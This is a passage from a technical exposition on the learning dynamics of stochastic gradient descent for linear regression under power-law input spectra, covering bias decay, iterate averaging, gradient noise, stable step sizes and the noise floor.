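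Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights instead of stopping early, has a similar boundary. Along a direction with eigenvalue $s$, it keeps a fraction $s/(s + \text{penalty})$ of the least-squares weight. If the penalty is $1/\tau$, ridge keeps half of the weight at $s = 1/\tau$, whereas gradient descent has fitted 63 per cent. Ali and colleagues proved that, with the penalty set to $1/\tau$, the expected squared distance from the true weights for gradient descent with infinitesimal steps is at most 1.69 times that for ridge, at every stopping time and for any feature matrix.

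### Equal variances

When all eigenvalues are equal, every direction has the same time constant, so the error shrinks at the same rate along each. Suppose we spread the total variance of the first 100 directions in the running example, 1.635, evenly over those directions. Each eigenvalue is then 0.0164, and with $\eta = 0.1$ each time constant is 612 steps. At step 612, 14 per cent of the squared error remains along every direction, and the cutoff jumps from 0 to 100.

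With the power-law spectrum, SGD fits direction 1 within a few dozen steps, but after 612 steps it has barely begun to fit direction 100. The online article *Why Momentum Really Works* describes the resulting learning curve as rapid progress in the first few iterations, followed by a slowdown once most of the remaining error lies in directions with small eigenvalues.

### Variance, importance and speed

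Each direction has an input variance $\lambda_i$ and a signal $\lambda_i (w^*_i)^2$, which measures the direction's importance to the target. SGD learns the direction at speed $\eta\lambda_i$, which depends on the inputs and the step size but not on the labels.

A direction can therefore have a large variance and no importance. If $w^*_1 = 0$, the weight along direction 1 starts at its correct value, so SGD has nothing to learn there. An important direction can also be slow to fit. If the label in the running example depended only on direction 100, with $w^*_{100} = 100$, that direction would contribute a variance of 1 to the label, but 82 per cent of the squared error would remain after 10,000 steps.

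In signal processing, the same update is known as the least-mean-squares (LMS) filter. Shensa (1978), in *Time Constants and Learning Curves of LMS Adaptive Filters*, a technical report for the US Navy, studied a filter that picks out a sine wave from white noise. The inputs have two directions with large eigenvalues, which contain the wave, and many with small eigenvalues, which contain only noise. The best weights lie entirely in the first two, so if the filter starts from zero, its learning curve has a single short time constant, unless the wave's frequency is close to either end of the range. The usual estimate, based on the smallest eigenvalue, is much longer. With two waves of nearly equal frequency, one of the signal directions becomes slow. This can delay the convergence of the weights without noticeably delaying that of the output, because each direction's contribution to the output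 error is multiplied by its eigenvalue.

In 2004, Flores and Widrow's *Assesment of the efficiency of the LMS algorithm based on spectral information* examined how much the match between inputs and target matters. It compared the total excess error of LMS over the whole run with that of an idealised algorithm that first rescales the inputs so that every direction learns at the same average speed. In one simulation, the largest eigenvalue was 5,709 times the smallest, but the target weights lay mostly in high-variance directions, and LMS accumulated only about half as much excess error as the idealised algorithm. In another, the ratio was only 75.4, but the target weights lay in low-variance directions, and LMS accumulated about 7.6 times as much. Judging by the eigenvalue ratio alone, one would have wrongly expected LMS to do worse in the first simulation than in the second.

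The formulas above explain these results. Summed over an unlimited run, the excess risk from direction $i$ is about $\delta_i(0)^2/(2\eta)$, because the eigenvalue cancels. A low-variance direction adds little risk at each step but keeps adding it for a long time. In the running example, directions 1 and 100 each contribute about 5 in total, direction 1 within some tens of steps and direction 100 over a few hundred thousand. The idealised algorithm gives all directions the same time constant, so its total is proportional to the initial excess risk, which is large when the target uses high-variance directions. It therefore does badly on the targets that suit LMS.

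### Learning time and the input mean

The mode-by-mode solution entered neural network research around 1990, when Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, calculated the learning time of a single linear unit from the spectrum of its inputs. They used gradient descent on a fixed training set, so their steps had no sampling noise. The matrix of second derivatives of the squared error is the input covariance matrix, so the weight error along each eigenvector is multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$ at every step, independently of the others. With $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$, the slowest direction has a time constant of $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ steps, which they took as the learning time.

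*Eigenvalues of covariance matrices* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1991) derives the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of a random data set. With $N$ independent, mean-zero input components and $p$ examples, the nonzero eigenvalues fill an interval that narrows as $p/N$ grows. Above $p/N = 1$, adding examples therefore reduces the number of training steps but increases the computation per step. The formula puts the minimum total computation at $p/N = 5.83$. In simulations with 100 inputs, training took longest at $p/N = 1$, as the formula predicts, and needed the least computation when $p/N$ was between 4 and 5.

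This measure of learning time is not useful for a power law with infinitely many directions. The eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to zero, so the ratio $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is infinite and training never finishes. The cutoff $k^*$ is still meaningful because it depends only on how many eigenvalues exceed $1/\tau$.

Their other result concerns inputs whose mean is not zero. If each of $N$ independent components has mean $m$ and variance $v$, then with many examples every diagonal entry of the second-moment matrix is $v + m^2$ and every other entry is $m^2$. The direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ has eigenvalue $Nm^2 + v$, and all the others have eigenvalue $v$. For 1,000 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the large eigenvalue is about 250 and the others are 0.083. With a step size of $1/250$, which suits the large eigenvalue, the other 999 directions have a time constant of about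 3,000 steps. Subtracting the mean from every input makes all the eigenvalues equal to $v$, and gradient descent with exact gradients and $\eta = 1/v$ then reaches the solution in one step.

A nonzero input mean slows SGD in the same way, because it adds to the total variance and so lowers the largest stable step size. Suppose every input in the running example had an extra coordinate with the constant value 10. The total variance would rise from 1.645 to 101.645. To keep the same safety margin, $\eta$ would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.0016, and 10,000 steps would give an effective time of 16 instead of 1,000. SGD would then largely fit only the first four of the original directions instead of the first 31. Subtracting the mean and giving the model a separate intercept restores the original run.

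Le Cun and colleagues used this to explain why networks with symmetric activation functions such as tanh train faster than networks with the logistic function, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and a positive mean in those inputs creates the large eigenvalue. They recommended subtracting a running average from each unit's output, or giving units with many inputs a smaller step size.

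Later work found the same effect in modern networks. *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (2019) shows that in a class of very wide networks, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the average gradients of the outputs, and subtracting the mean output can remove these eigenvalues. *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) finds an outlying eigenvalue in networks whose activations are powers of ReLU. Unless one centres the activations first, a step size chosen for the other eigenvalues makes training unstable as these networks grow.

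## The bias left after a limited number of steps

The bias adds up what remains to be learned along all the directions. Training starts at $w = 0$, so direction $i$ initially contributes its whole signal $\lambda_i (w^*_i)^2$ to the excess risk. With exact gradients, each step multiplies the squared weight error by $(1 - \eta\lambda_i)^2$, so after $T$ steps

$$\text{bias}(\tau) = \sum_i \lambda_i (w^*_i)^2 (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^{2T} \approx \sum_i \lambda_i (w^*_i)^2\, e^{-2\lambda_i \tau}.$$

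A computer can evaluate this sum for any measured spectrum and signal. When both follow power laws, a short formula that depends only on $a$, $b$ and $\tau$ replaces it.

### The exponent from the unfitted tail

The quickest derivation treats the head as completely fitted and the tail as untouched. The bias is then the signal beyond the cutoff $k^*$, which is close to the area under the curve $x^{-b}$ to the right of $k^*$:

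$$\sum_{i > k^*} i^{-b} \approx \frac{(k^*)^{-(b-1)}}{b-1}.$$

Since $k^*$ is about $\tau^{1/a}$, the bias falls in proportion to $\tau^{-(b-1)/a}$. Lavie and colleagues obtain the exponent for SGD by the same argument. A large $b$ speeds up the decline by leaving little signal in the tail, and a large $a$ slows it because the cutoff advances more slowly.

In the running example ($a = b = 2$, $\tau = 1{,}000$), the cutoff is 31 and the signal beyond it is 0.032. This overestimates the remaining bias because the squared error along a direction shrinks twice as fast as the error itself, so SGD has already removed much of the risk just beyond direction 31. Moving the cutoff to direction 45, where $2\lambda_i\tau = 1$, lowers the estimate to 0.022.

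### The constant from an integral

For an accurate value, replace the sum by an integral over a continuous index $x$ and substitute $u = 2\tau x^{-a}$:

$$\int_0^\infty x^{-b} e^{-2\tau x^{-a}}\,dx = \frac{1}{a}\,(2\tau)^{-(b-1)/a} \int_0^\infty u^{\frac{b-1}{a} - 1} e^{-u}\,du .$$

The last integral is the gamma function $\Gamma$ evaluated at $(b-1)/a$. The gamma function extends the factorial to fractions, with $\Gamma(n) = (n-1)!$ for whole numbers and $\Gamma(1/2) = \sqrt{\pi}$. The bias is therefore

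$$\text{bias}(\tau) \approx \frac{1}{a}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{b-1}{a}\right)(2\tau)^{-(b-1)/a}.$$

In the running example, the remaining bias is $\tfrac12\sqrt{\pi}/\sqrt{2000} = 0.0198$, or 1.2 per cent of the initial 1.645. The exponent is $1/2$, so halving the bias takes four times as many steps.

The formula equals the signal beyond direction $(2\tau)^{1/a}$ multiplied by $\Gamma(1 + (b-1)/a)$, a factor between 0.886 and 1 when $(b-1)/a$ is at most 1. One can therefore estimate the bias without fitting exponents by finding the direction whose eigenvalue is $1/(2\tau)$ and reading the unexplained variance beyond it from the curve used to estimate $b$.

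Paquette and colleagues find the same constant in a model that receives the inputs through a random projection. One term of their loss curve, which they call "aligned features", is the loss that gradient descent would have without the projection. Their expression for this term is the formula above with $a = 2\alpha$ and $b = 2\alpha + 2\beta$.

Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the exponent with Laplace's method, which replaces the integrand with a bell curve around its peak. The largest term belongs to direction $(2a\tau/b)^{1/a}$, again direction 45 in the example. The method gets the exponent right, but for $a = b = 2$ it gives only about half of the true constant, because the terms fall off slowly past the peak. Direction 45 contributes less than 1 per cent of the remaining bias, and half of the bias comes from directions beyond 94.

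The formula holds even if the signal in individual directions oscillates instead of following a power law. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, derive it for wide networks that stay close to their starting point, and assume a power law only for the eigenvalues and for the summed signal beyond each index. If every second direction in the running example had no signal and the others had twice as much, the long-run bias would be the same.

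Velikanov and Yarotsky also calculate the exponents, rather than fitting them, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the inputs have $p$ coordinates, then $a = 1 + 1/p$. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of a region, as in classification, then $b = 1 + 1/p$ and the bias falls as $\tau^{-1/(p+1)}$. With four coordinates, halving the bias requires training for 32 times as long. A smoother target, generated by a random ReLU network, has $b = 1 + 3/p$, and with four coordinates halving the bias requires training for only about 3.2 times as long. Their simulations in two and four dimensions, with 3,000 hidden units and 10,000 examples, agreed with these rates.

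The integral treats training as continuous, but discrete steps barely change the result. *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions* (2022), a later paper by the same two researchers, keeps the factors $(1 - \eta\lambda)^{2T}$ and derives the same limit. For step sizes between $1/\lambda_1$ and $2/\lambda_1$, overshooting along the leading directions adds only an exponentially decaying term. In the running example with exact gradients and $\eta = 1.9$, direction 1 contributes $7 \times 10^{-10}$ to a bias of 0.045 after 100 steps.

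### Easier and harder targets

The table keeps the inputs of the running example and changes only the target. The weights are now $w^*_i = i^{(2-b)/2}$.

| $b$ | Exponent $(b-1)/a$ | Bias at the start | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Steps to halve the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.61 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 16 times as many |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 4 times as many |
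| 3 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.000025 | twice as many |

After 10,000 steps, SGD has fitted the same 31 directions for all three targets, but 10 per cent of the initial bias remains for $b = 1.5$, 1.2 per cent for $b = 2$ and 0.02 per cent for $b = 3$. SGD would need about 350 million steps to reduce the bias to 0.020 for $b = 1.5$, the hardest target.

Changing the spectrum instead of the target also has a large effect. If the signal stays at $i^{-2}$ but the eigenvalues decay more slowly, with $a = 1.2$ instead of $a = 2$, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The total input variance also rises, from 1.645 to 5.59, so keeping the same safety margin requires reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.029. Even so, the bias after 10,000 steps is 0.0046, less than a quarter of its value for $a = 2$. A flatter spectrum therefore reduces the bias if the signal remains concentrated in the leading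 directions.

With the conversion $b = 1 + 2ar$, the exponent of the bias is $2r$, where $r$ is the source exponent, so the earlier estimates of $r$ for image data show how many more steps are needed to reduce the bias. For CIFAR-10 with the RBF kernel, $r = 0.10$, so ten times as many steps remove 37 per cent of the bias, and halving it takes 32 times as many. With the polynomial kernel, $r = 0.07$, and halving the bias takes roughly 140 times as many steps. For MNIST, $r = 0.5$, and ten times as many steps remove 90 per cent of the bias.

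### Why a sum of exponentials falls as a power law

Each term of the bias decays exponentially, but their sum does not, because the time constants range from 10 steps for direction 1 to 10 million steps for direction 1,000. At any moment, the fast terms have vanished, the slow ones have hardly changed, and only those near the cutoff are decaying noticeably. As training continues, the cutoff moves to slower terms.

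The slope of the curve on a log-log plot makes this precise. Differentiating the sum gives

$$-\frac{d \log \text{bias}}{d \log \tau} = \text{the average of } 2\lambda_i\tau \text{ over the remaining bias},$$

where each direction counts in proportion to the bias it still contributes. For a single exponential, this average grows in proportion to $\tau$, and the log-log curve bends down ever more steeply. For a power-law spectrum, the directions with large $\lambda_i$ drop out of the average as quickly as $\tau$ grows. The average stays at $(b-1)/a$, and the curve is a straight line. In the running example the line begins early. After ten steps the exact bias is 0.631 and the formula gives 0.627.

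*A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions* (2022) states that the bias cannot decay exponentially if the eigenvalues tend to zero and infinitely many directions carry some error. This is because the bias is at least as large as any one of its terms, and for any exponential rate, some term decays more slowly.

For the 100 equal-variance directions considered earlier, the bias after 100 steps is 1.18, compared with 0.198 for the running example. After 1,000 steps the two are almost equal, at 0.062 and 0.063. After 10,000 steps the equal-variance problem has a bias of about $10^{-14}$, while the running example still has a bias of 0.020.

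### When the number of directions is finite

If there are only $d$ directions, the smallest eigenvalue is $d^{-a}$ and the slowest term decays as $e^{-2\tau d^{-a}}$. The power law can last only until $\tau$ is about $d^a$, when SGD starts to fit the last direction. After that, the slowest term dominates and the bias falls exponentially at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue.

Cutting off the running example after 1,000 directions puts this point at $\tau = 10^6$, or ten million steps.

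| Steps | $\tau$ | Bias, infinitely many directions | Bias, 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^3$ | 0.0198 | 0.0188 |
| $10^5$ | $10^4$ | 0.0063 | 0.0053 |
| $10^6$ | $10^5$ | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| $10^7$ | $10^6$ | 0.00063 | 0.000029 |
| $10^8$ | $10^7$ | 0.00020 | $5 \times 10^{-14}$ |

The two columns separate well before $d^a$. At a tenth of that time, the finite problem has only half the bias that the power law predicts, because the other half would be in directions that do not exist. A log-log plot of such a run bends gently downwards for a long time before it drops steeply, and a line fitted through the bend overestimates the exponent. This hardly matters for large models. With a million directions, $a = 1.35$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the crossover is at a $\tau$ of about 126 million. If a model has fewer parameters than the inputs have directions, the bias reaches a floor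 instead of declining exponentially.

De Sa, Ahle and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra*, study this transition for SGD that reuses a fixed data set whose labels a linear model can fit exactly. They describe the spectrum from its lower end, assuming that the fraction of eigenvalues below $\lambda$ is about $Q\lambda^\beta$. The smallest of $d$ eigenvalues lies where this fraction is about $1/d$, so it is roughly $d^{-1/\beta}$. The error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the number $n$ of passes through the data until $n$ is about $d^{1/\beta}$. Far beyond that point, it falls exponentially at the rate of the smallest eigenvalue. Around the crossover, the error depends on a few of the smallest eigenvalues, so it varies strongly from one random data set to the next.

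Their longest simulation uses 256 Gaussian examples in 256 dimensions, for which $\beta = 1/2$. The error falls exponentially for about the first 256 steps, then as $n^{-1/2}$ until about step $256^3$ (17 million), and then exponentially again. This error is the squared distance between $w$ and $w^*$, which counts all directions equally. The training loss weights each direction by its eigenvalue $\lambda$, so it falls one power faster, as $n^{-(\beta+1)}$.

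The exponent $\beta$ does not measure $a$. These experiments use as many examples as dimensions, and De Sa and colleagues note that with Gaussian data in any other proportion, the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero and the power law disappears. They also fitted $\beta$ to image features and to text embeddings, each with 512 examples in 512 dimensions, and found 0.46 and 0.47, almost the Gaussian value. Yet the variance effectively spans about 40 directions for the image features, 98 for the text embeddings and 257 for the Gaussian data. The exponents are probably similar despite these different spectra because the data matrix is square in each case. Their proof of the transition also treats the eigenvalues as independent random draws, whereas the eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other. The crossover occurs at the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue regardless of these details.

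Their correction for finite $d$ also applies to the bias formula. It starts the gamma integral at $2\tau\lambda_{\min}$ instead of at zero, which excludes eigenvalues below $\lambda_{\min}$ that the covariance does not have. The last column of the table follows from the same truncation. De Sa and colleagues add a separate term for the smallest eigenvalue. With this correction, they predicted the error of a tiny transformer language model from about step 1,000 onwards when training only its last layer.

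### Averaging the iterates

The bias formula describes the final weights. Many analyses of SGD use the average of all the weight vectors from the run instead, because averaging reduces noise. The early weights, however, add to the bias. Along direction $i$, the average of $(1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t$ over the $T$ steps is

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^T}{\lambda_i\tau},$$

which is about $1/(\lambda_i\tau)$ in the head. The head errors therefore shrink only in inverse proportion to $\tau$ instead of exponentially.

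The upper and lower bounds of Zou and colleagues on the bias of the averaged weights are both multiples of the same expression:

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2}\sum_{i \le k^*} \frac{(w^*_i)^2}{\lambda_i} + \sum_{i > k^*} \lambda_i (w^*_i)^2 .$$

In the running example the head sum is 0.010 and the tail sum 0.032, a total of 0.042. The multiples in the two bounds differ by a factor of 200, so the bounds show how the bias scales but do not determine its value. Evaluating the integral with the averaged factor gives a bias of 0.031, compared with 0.020 for the final weights. The head supplies 23 per cent of the bias with averaging and less than 5 per cent for the final weights.

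The exponent is unchanged as long as $b$ is below $2a + 1$. The terms of the head sum are $i^{2a-b}$, so the sum grows as $(k^*)^{2a-b+1}$, and dividing by $\tau^2$ gives $\tau^{-(b-1)/a}$ again. When $b$ exceeds $2a + 1$, the head sum converges to a constant, and the bias falls as $\tau^{-2}$ however large $b$ is. Nearly all of the bias then comes from the early errors along the first few directions.

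For $a = 2$, this saturation occurs only when $b$ is above 5. With $b = 7$ and $\tau = 1{,}000$, the averaged weights have a bias of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, nearly 10,000 times the final weights' bias of $1.25 \times 10^{-10}$. None of the image data sets in the earlier table comes close to this regime. The nearest is MNIST, where $b$ is 2.5 and the threshold is 4.

Zou and colleagues also analyse tail averaging, which leaves the early part of the run out of the average. Averaging only the second half of the steps multiplies the head errors by a further factor of $e^{-\lambda_i\tau/2}$. This reduces the bias to 0.023 in the running example and to $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ for $b = 7$, which removes most of the bias that averaging adds.

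### Targets with gaps in their signal

The formula assumes that the signal decreases smoothly along the directions, but a target can depend on only a few leading directions and a few late ones. If the inputs are those of the running example and the label depends only on direction 1, with a signal of 1, and direction 100, with a signal of 0.5, the bias after $\tau$ is $e^{-2\tau} + 0.5\,e^{-0.0002\,\tau}$, up to a small correction for finite steps.

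| Steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.068 | 0.0012 |

SGD fits direction 1 within a few dozen steps. The bias then falls by only 2 per cent between steps 100 and 1,000, which on its own would look like convergence. Between steps 10,000 and 300,000, the bias falls by a factor of more than 300, although the data and step size stay the same. No power law fitted to the first thousand steps would predict this drop.

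The unexplained variance does predict the remaining bias. For this target, the curve falls to 0.5 at the first direction, stays flat up to direction 99 and drops to zero at direction 100. A straight line through it would give a meaningless $b$, so one should plot the curve before fitting an exponent. When the curve has steps like this, the sum over the measured directions is more reliable than the formula.

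At any one time, the partly fitted directions span a 4.7-fold range of indices for $a = 2$ and a 13-fold range for $a = 1.2$. Two groups of directions produce a clear plateau in the learning curve only if the gap between their indices is much wider than this range. When the spectrum decays slowly, even a target with sizeable gaps therefore produces a fairly smooth curve.

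## Gradient noise, stable step sizes and variance

The bias does not include the scatter of individual runs around their average path. This scatter increases the expected squared weight errors, and therefore the excess risk, even along directions where the average weight is exactly right. For Gaussian inputs, we can calculate these expected squared errors exactly, step by step.

### A recursion for the squared errors

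Let $q_k = \mathbb{E}\,\delta_k^2$ be the expected squared weight error along direction $k$, and let $L = \sum_k \lambda_k q_k$ be the expected excess risk. To update $q_k$, we square the update for $\delta_k$ that gave the average path and average over the example. The average of $x_k^2 x_j^2$ is $\lambda_k \lambda_j$ for two different directions and $3\lambda_k^2$ for a direction with itself. With batches of $m$ examples and label noise independent of the inputs, this gives the recursion of Bordelon and Pehlevan:

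$$q_k \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda_k)^2 q_k + \frac{\eta^2}{m}\lambda_k^2\, q_k + \frac{\eta^2}{m}\lambda_k L + \frac{\eta^2}{m}\lambda_k \sigma^2 .$$

The first term is the exact-gradient step, which shrinks the error. The second is gradient noise proportional to the error along direction $k$. The third, proportional to $\lambda_k$, adds error from every direction because $L$ sums over all of them. The fourth is the label noise, also scaled by $\lambda_k$. The last two terms sum to $\eta^2\lambda_k/m$ times the total risk $L + \sigma^2$, so the model's own prediction error affects each weight the same way label noise does.

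Without label noise, the recursion multiplies the vector of squared errors by a fixed matrix at every step:

$$A = \mathrm{diag}\big((1-\eta\lambda_k)^2\big) + \frac{\eta^2}{m}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_k^2) + \frac{\eta^2}{m}\,\lambda\lambda^\top ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the vector of eigenvalues. The expected excess risk after $t$ steps is $\lambda^\top A^t q(0)$. Only the last part of $A$ has entries off the diagonal, and these couple the directions. As $m$ grows, every entry of $A$ falls or stays the same, so for a fixed number of steps a larger batch never increases the expected excess risk.

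The directions are coupled because one example usually has nonzero coordinates along many of them. If each input lies along only one eigenvector, as when each word has its own input coordinate, a step changes only one weight and errors do not spread to other directions. Zou and colleagues note that their assumptions exclude such inputs.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also give a formula for how much the loss varies between runs, but it treats the weight errors as Gaussian with mean zero. At step 0, the formula gives a standard deviation as large as the loss, even though every run starts from the same weights, so it is unreliable early in training.

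### Error in a direction that began correct

Suppose the data covariance has two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.01, and the target depends only on the first direction, with $w^* = (1, 0)$. SGD starts from $w = 0$ with step size $\eta = 0.1$, one example per step and no label noise. The weight along direction 2 starts at its correct value, 0.

Suppose the first example is $x = (1.2,\, 0.1)$ with label 1.2. The prediction is 0, so the step moves the weights by $0.1 \times 1.2 \times x = (0.144,\, 0.012)$. The second weight should have stayed at 0. Another example might have moved it in the opposite direction, so its average is still 0, but its average square is now positive. The table compares the expected excess risk from the recursion with the risk under exact gradients.

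| Steps | From direction 1 | From direction 2 | Total with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.83 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.0095 | $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0052 |
| 100 | $3.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 1,000 | $5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | below $10^{-90}$ |

The error along direction 2 peaks after about 25 steps, when the typical second weight is about 0.024 from zero. By then SGD has nearly finished learning direction 1, so it adds little new error to direction 2, but the existing error decays slowly, with a time constant of 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, direction 2 accounts for 94 per cent of the remaining risk, and the total remaining risk is more than 7,000 times what exact gradients would leave.

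The amounts are tiny here, but the same transfer happens in every problem with Gaussian inputs. It also limits the step size, because the extra error adds to the risk that drives the next steps.

### The largest stable step size

Suppose SGD runs for so long with $m = 1$ that the squared errors stop changing. Setting both sides of the recursion equal gives

$$q_k = \frac{\eta\,(L + \sigma^2)}{2(1 - \eta\lambda_k)} .$$

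Multiplying by $\lambda_k$ and summing over all directions gives an equation for $L$ alone:

$$L = S\,(L + \sigma^2), \qquad S = \frac12 \sum_k \frac{\eta\lambda_k}{1 - \eta\lambda_k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{S}{1 - S}\,\sigma^2 .$$

The result applies only if $S < 1$. Valeyre proved in November 2026 that the expected squared errors converge exactly when $S < 1$ and $\eta < 1/\lambda_1$, and noted that signal-processing researchers had found the same condition for LMS filters in the 1980s. For small steps, $S$ is about half of $\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the total input variance.

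Paquette and colleagues write the same dynamics as a Volterra equation, in which the present value of a quantity depends on a weighted sum of its past values. Unrolling the recursion over time, and adding label noise, which they leave out, gives

$$L(t) = F(t) + \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} K(t-1-s)\,\big(L(s) + \sigma^2\big), \qquad K(u) = \eta^2 \sum_k \lambda_k^2 \rho_k^{\,u},$$

with $\rho_k = (1-\eta\lambda_k)^2 + \eta^2\lambda_k^2$. $F(t)$ is what remains of the starting error, which is almost the bias. $K(u)$ is the excess risk still present $u$ steps after a step taken at a total risk of 1. Summed over all later steps, $K$ comes to $S$. Each unit of risk therefore produces $S$ further units over time, and these produce $S^2$ more. If $S$ is below 1, the series adds up to a finite amount. Otherwise the risk grows without limit.

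In the running example $S$ is 0.088. Without label noise, the expected excess risk after 10,000 steps is 0.0217 and the bias is 0.0198, so the random choice of examples raises the risk by about a tenth. This contribution can dominate when the target is easy enough. Under a power law, $K$ falls as $\tau^{-(2 - 1/a)}$ and the bias as $\tau^{-(b-1)/a}$, so the scatter left over from early training decays more slowly than the bias when $b > 2a$. None of the image data sets in the earlier table meets this condition.

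The step size at which $S = 1$ depends on the spectrum. Valeyre reports a critical value of 0.306 for $a = 2$ with 100 or more directions. The gradient in that paper includes a factor of 2, so the limit in the units used here is $\eta = 0.61$. The table lists the step sizes at which $S = 1$ for $\lambda_i = i^{-a}$ with other exponents.

| $a$ | 1,000 directions | 100,000 directions | Infinitely many |
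|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal variances) | 0.0020 | 0.000020 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.0032 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

When $a$ is above 1, adding low-variance directions hardly changes the total variance, so the largest stable step size approaches a constant as the dimension $N$ grows. At $a = 1$ it falls as $1/\log N$, and below 1 it falls as $N^{-(1-a)}$, which is why Paquette and colleagues have to shrink their step size as $N$ grows.

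Given a measured spectrum, one can bound the largest stable step size without solving an equation. Besides the upper bound of $2/\mathrm{tr}(H)$, Valeyre gives a lower bound of $2/(\mathrm{tr}(H) + 2\lambda_1)$, and the two are close whenever no single direction dominates the total variance. In the running example, the bounds are 1.22 and 0.55, far apart because direction 1 holds most of the variance. The example's step size of 0.1 is about a sixth of the exact limit.

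Inputs with heavier tails lower the step-size limit, though usually not by much in high dimensions. For $N$ independent inputs of variance 1 whose fourth moment is $\kappa$, the limit is $2/(N + \kappa - 1)$. Gaussian inputs have $\kappa = 3$, and inputs that are always $+1$ or $-1$ have $\kappa = 1$.

Larger batches raise the step-size limit because they reduce the scatter. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the batch size until the batch reaches about $\mathrm{tr}(H)/\lambda_1$ examples, then levels off at $2/\lambda_1$, the limit for exact gradients. With 1,000 directions of equal variance, increasing the batch from one example to 16 raises the limit from 0.0020 to 0.031. In the running example, $\mathrm{tr}(H)/\lambda_1$ is 1.6, so a batch of 16 brings the limit to between 1.72 and 1.88, close to the maximum of 2.

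### The noise floor of a constant step size

The same stationary solution tells us how much risk label noise leaves behind. SGD with a constant step size never settles on $w^*$. Each new noisy label pushes the weights away again, and at some point these pushes balance the shrinking of the old errors. The excess risk is then

$$L = \frac{S}{1-S}\,\sigma^2 \approx \tfrac12\,\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(H)\,\sigma^2 .$$

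In the running example, this noise floor is $0.082\,\sigma^2$ by the approximate formula and $0.097\,\sigma^2$ by the exact one. Signal-processing engineers call the ratio of the floor to $\sigma^2$ the misadjustment. It grows in proportion to $\eta$ for small steps and much faster near the stability limit, as these values for the running example's spectrum show.

| Step size $\eta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
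|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor, in units of $\sigma^2$ | 0.0084 | 0.097 | 0.46 | 2.1 | diverges |

All the weights end up with almost the same variance, about $\eta\sigma^2/2$. For $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the typical error is about 0.23 per weight, however little the inputs vary along that direction. Directions with high input variance still account for most of the risk floor, because the risk multiplies each squared error by $\lambda_k$.

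The head directions also reach their final scatter first. They account for most of the floor, so most of it appears early. Direction 1 contributes more than half of the floor within a few dozen steps, and after 10,000 steps the variance is within about 1 per cent of its final value. Further training at the same step size still lowers the bias but not the floor. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance after 10,000 steps is almost five times the bias.

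### Averaging and the effective dimension

Averaging all the weight vectors from the run removes most of this noise. To see how much, start at $w = w^*$, so that label noise is the only source of error, and ignore the small contribution from the model's own prediction error. The noisy label at step $s$ moves the weight along direction $k$ by $\eta\,\varepsilon x_k$, and later steps shrink this shift by a factor $1 - \eta\lambda_k$ each time. Its total contribution to the average of $T$ weight vectors is therefore

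$$\frac{\eta\,\varepsilon x_k}{T}\Big(1 + (1-\eta\lambda_k) + (1-\eta\lambda_k)^2 + \dots\Big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon x_k}{\lambda_k T}\Big(1 - e^{-\lambda_k \eta (T-s)}\Big).$$

The step size has disappeared except in the exponent. A larger step makes a bigger error, but SGD also corrects it sooner.

The contributions from different steps are independent, so their variances add up. Each has a variance of at most $\sigma^2\lambda_k(1 - e^{-\lambda_k\tau})^2/(\lambda_k T)^2$. Multiplying by $\lambda_k$ to convert to risk and summing over $T$ steps bounds the contribution of direction $k$ by

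$$\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda_k\tau}\big)^2 .$$

In the head, the bracket is at most 1, so each direction costs at most $\sigma^2/T$, the usual price of estimating one coefficient from $T$ samples. In the tail, the bracket is at most $\lambda_k\tau$, so barely fitted directions collect little noise. Adding everything up for one example per step, where the number of samples $N$ equals $T$, gives

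$$\text{variance} \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2 D}{N}, \qquad D = k^* + \tau^2 \sum_{i > k^*} \lambda_i^2 .$$

The effective dimension $D$ is thus the number of coefficients that SGD in effect estimates from the data. If $\lambda_i = i^{-a}$, the tail sum is about $\tau^{1/a}/(2a-1)$, so

$$D \approx \frac{2a}{2a-1}\,\tau^{1/a} .$$

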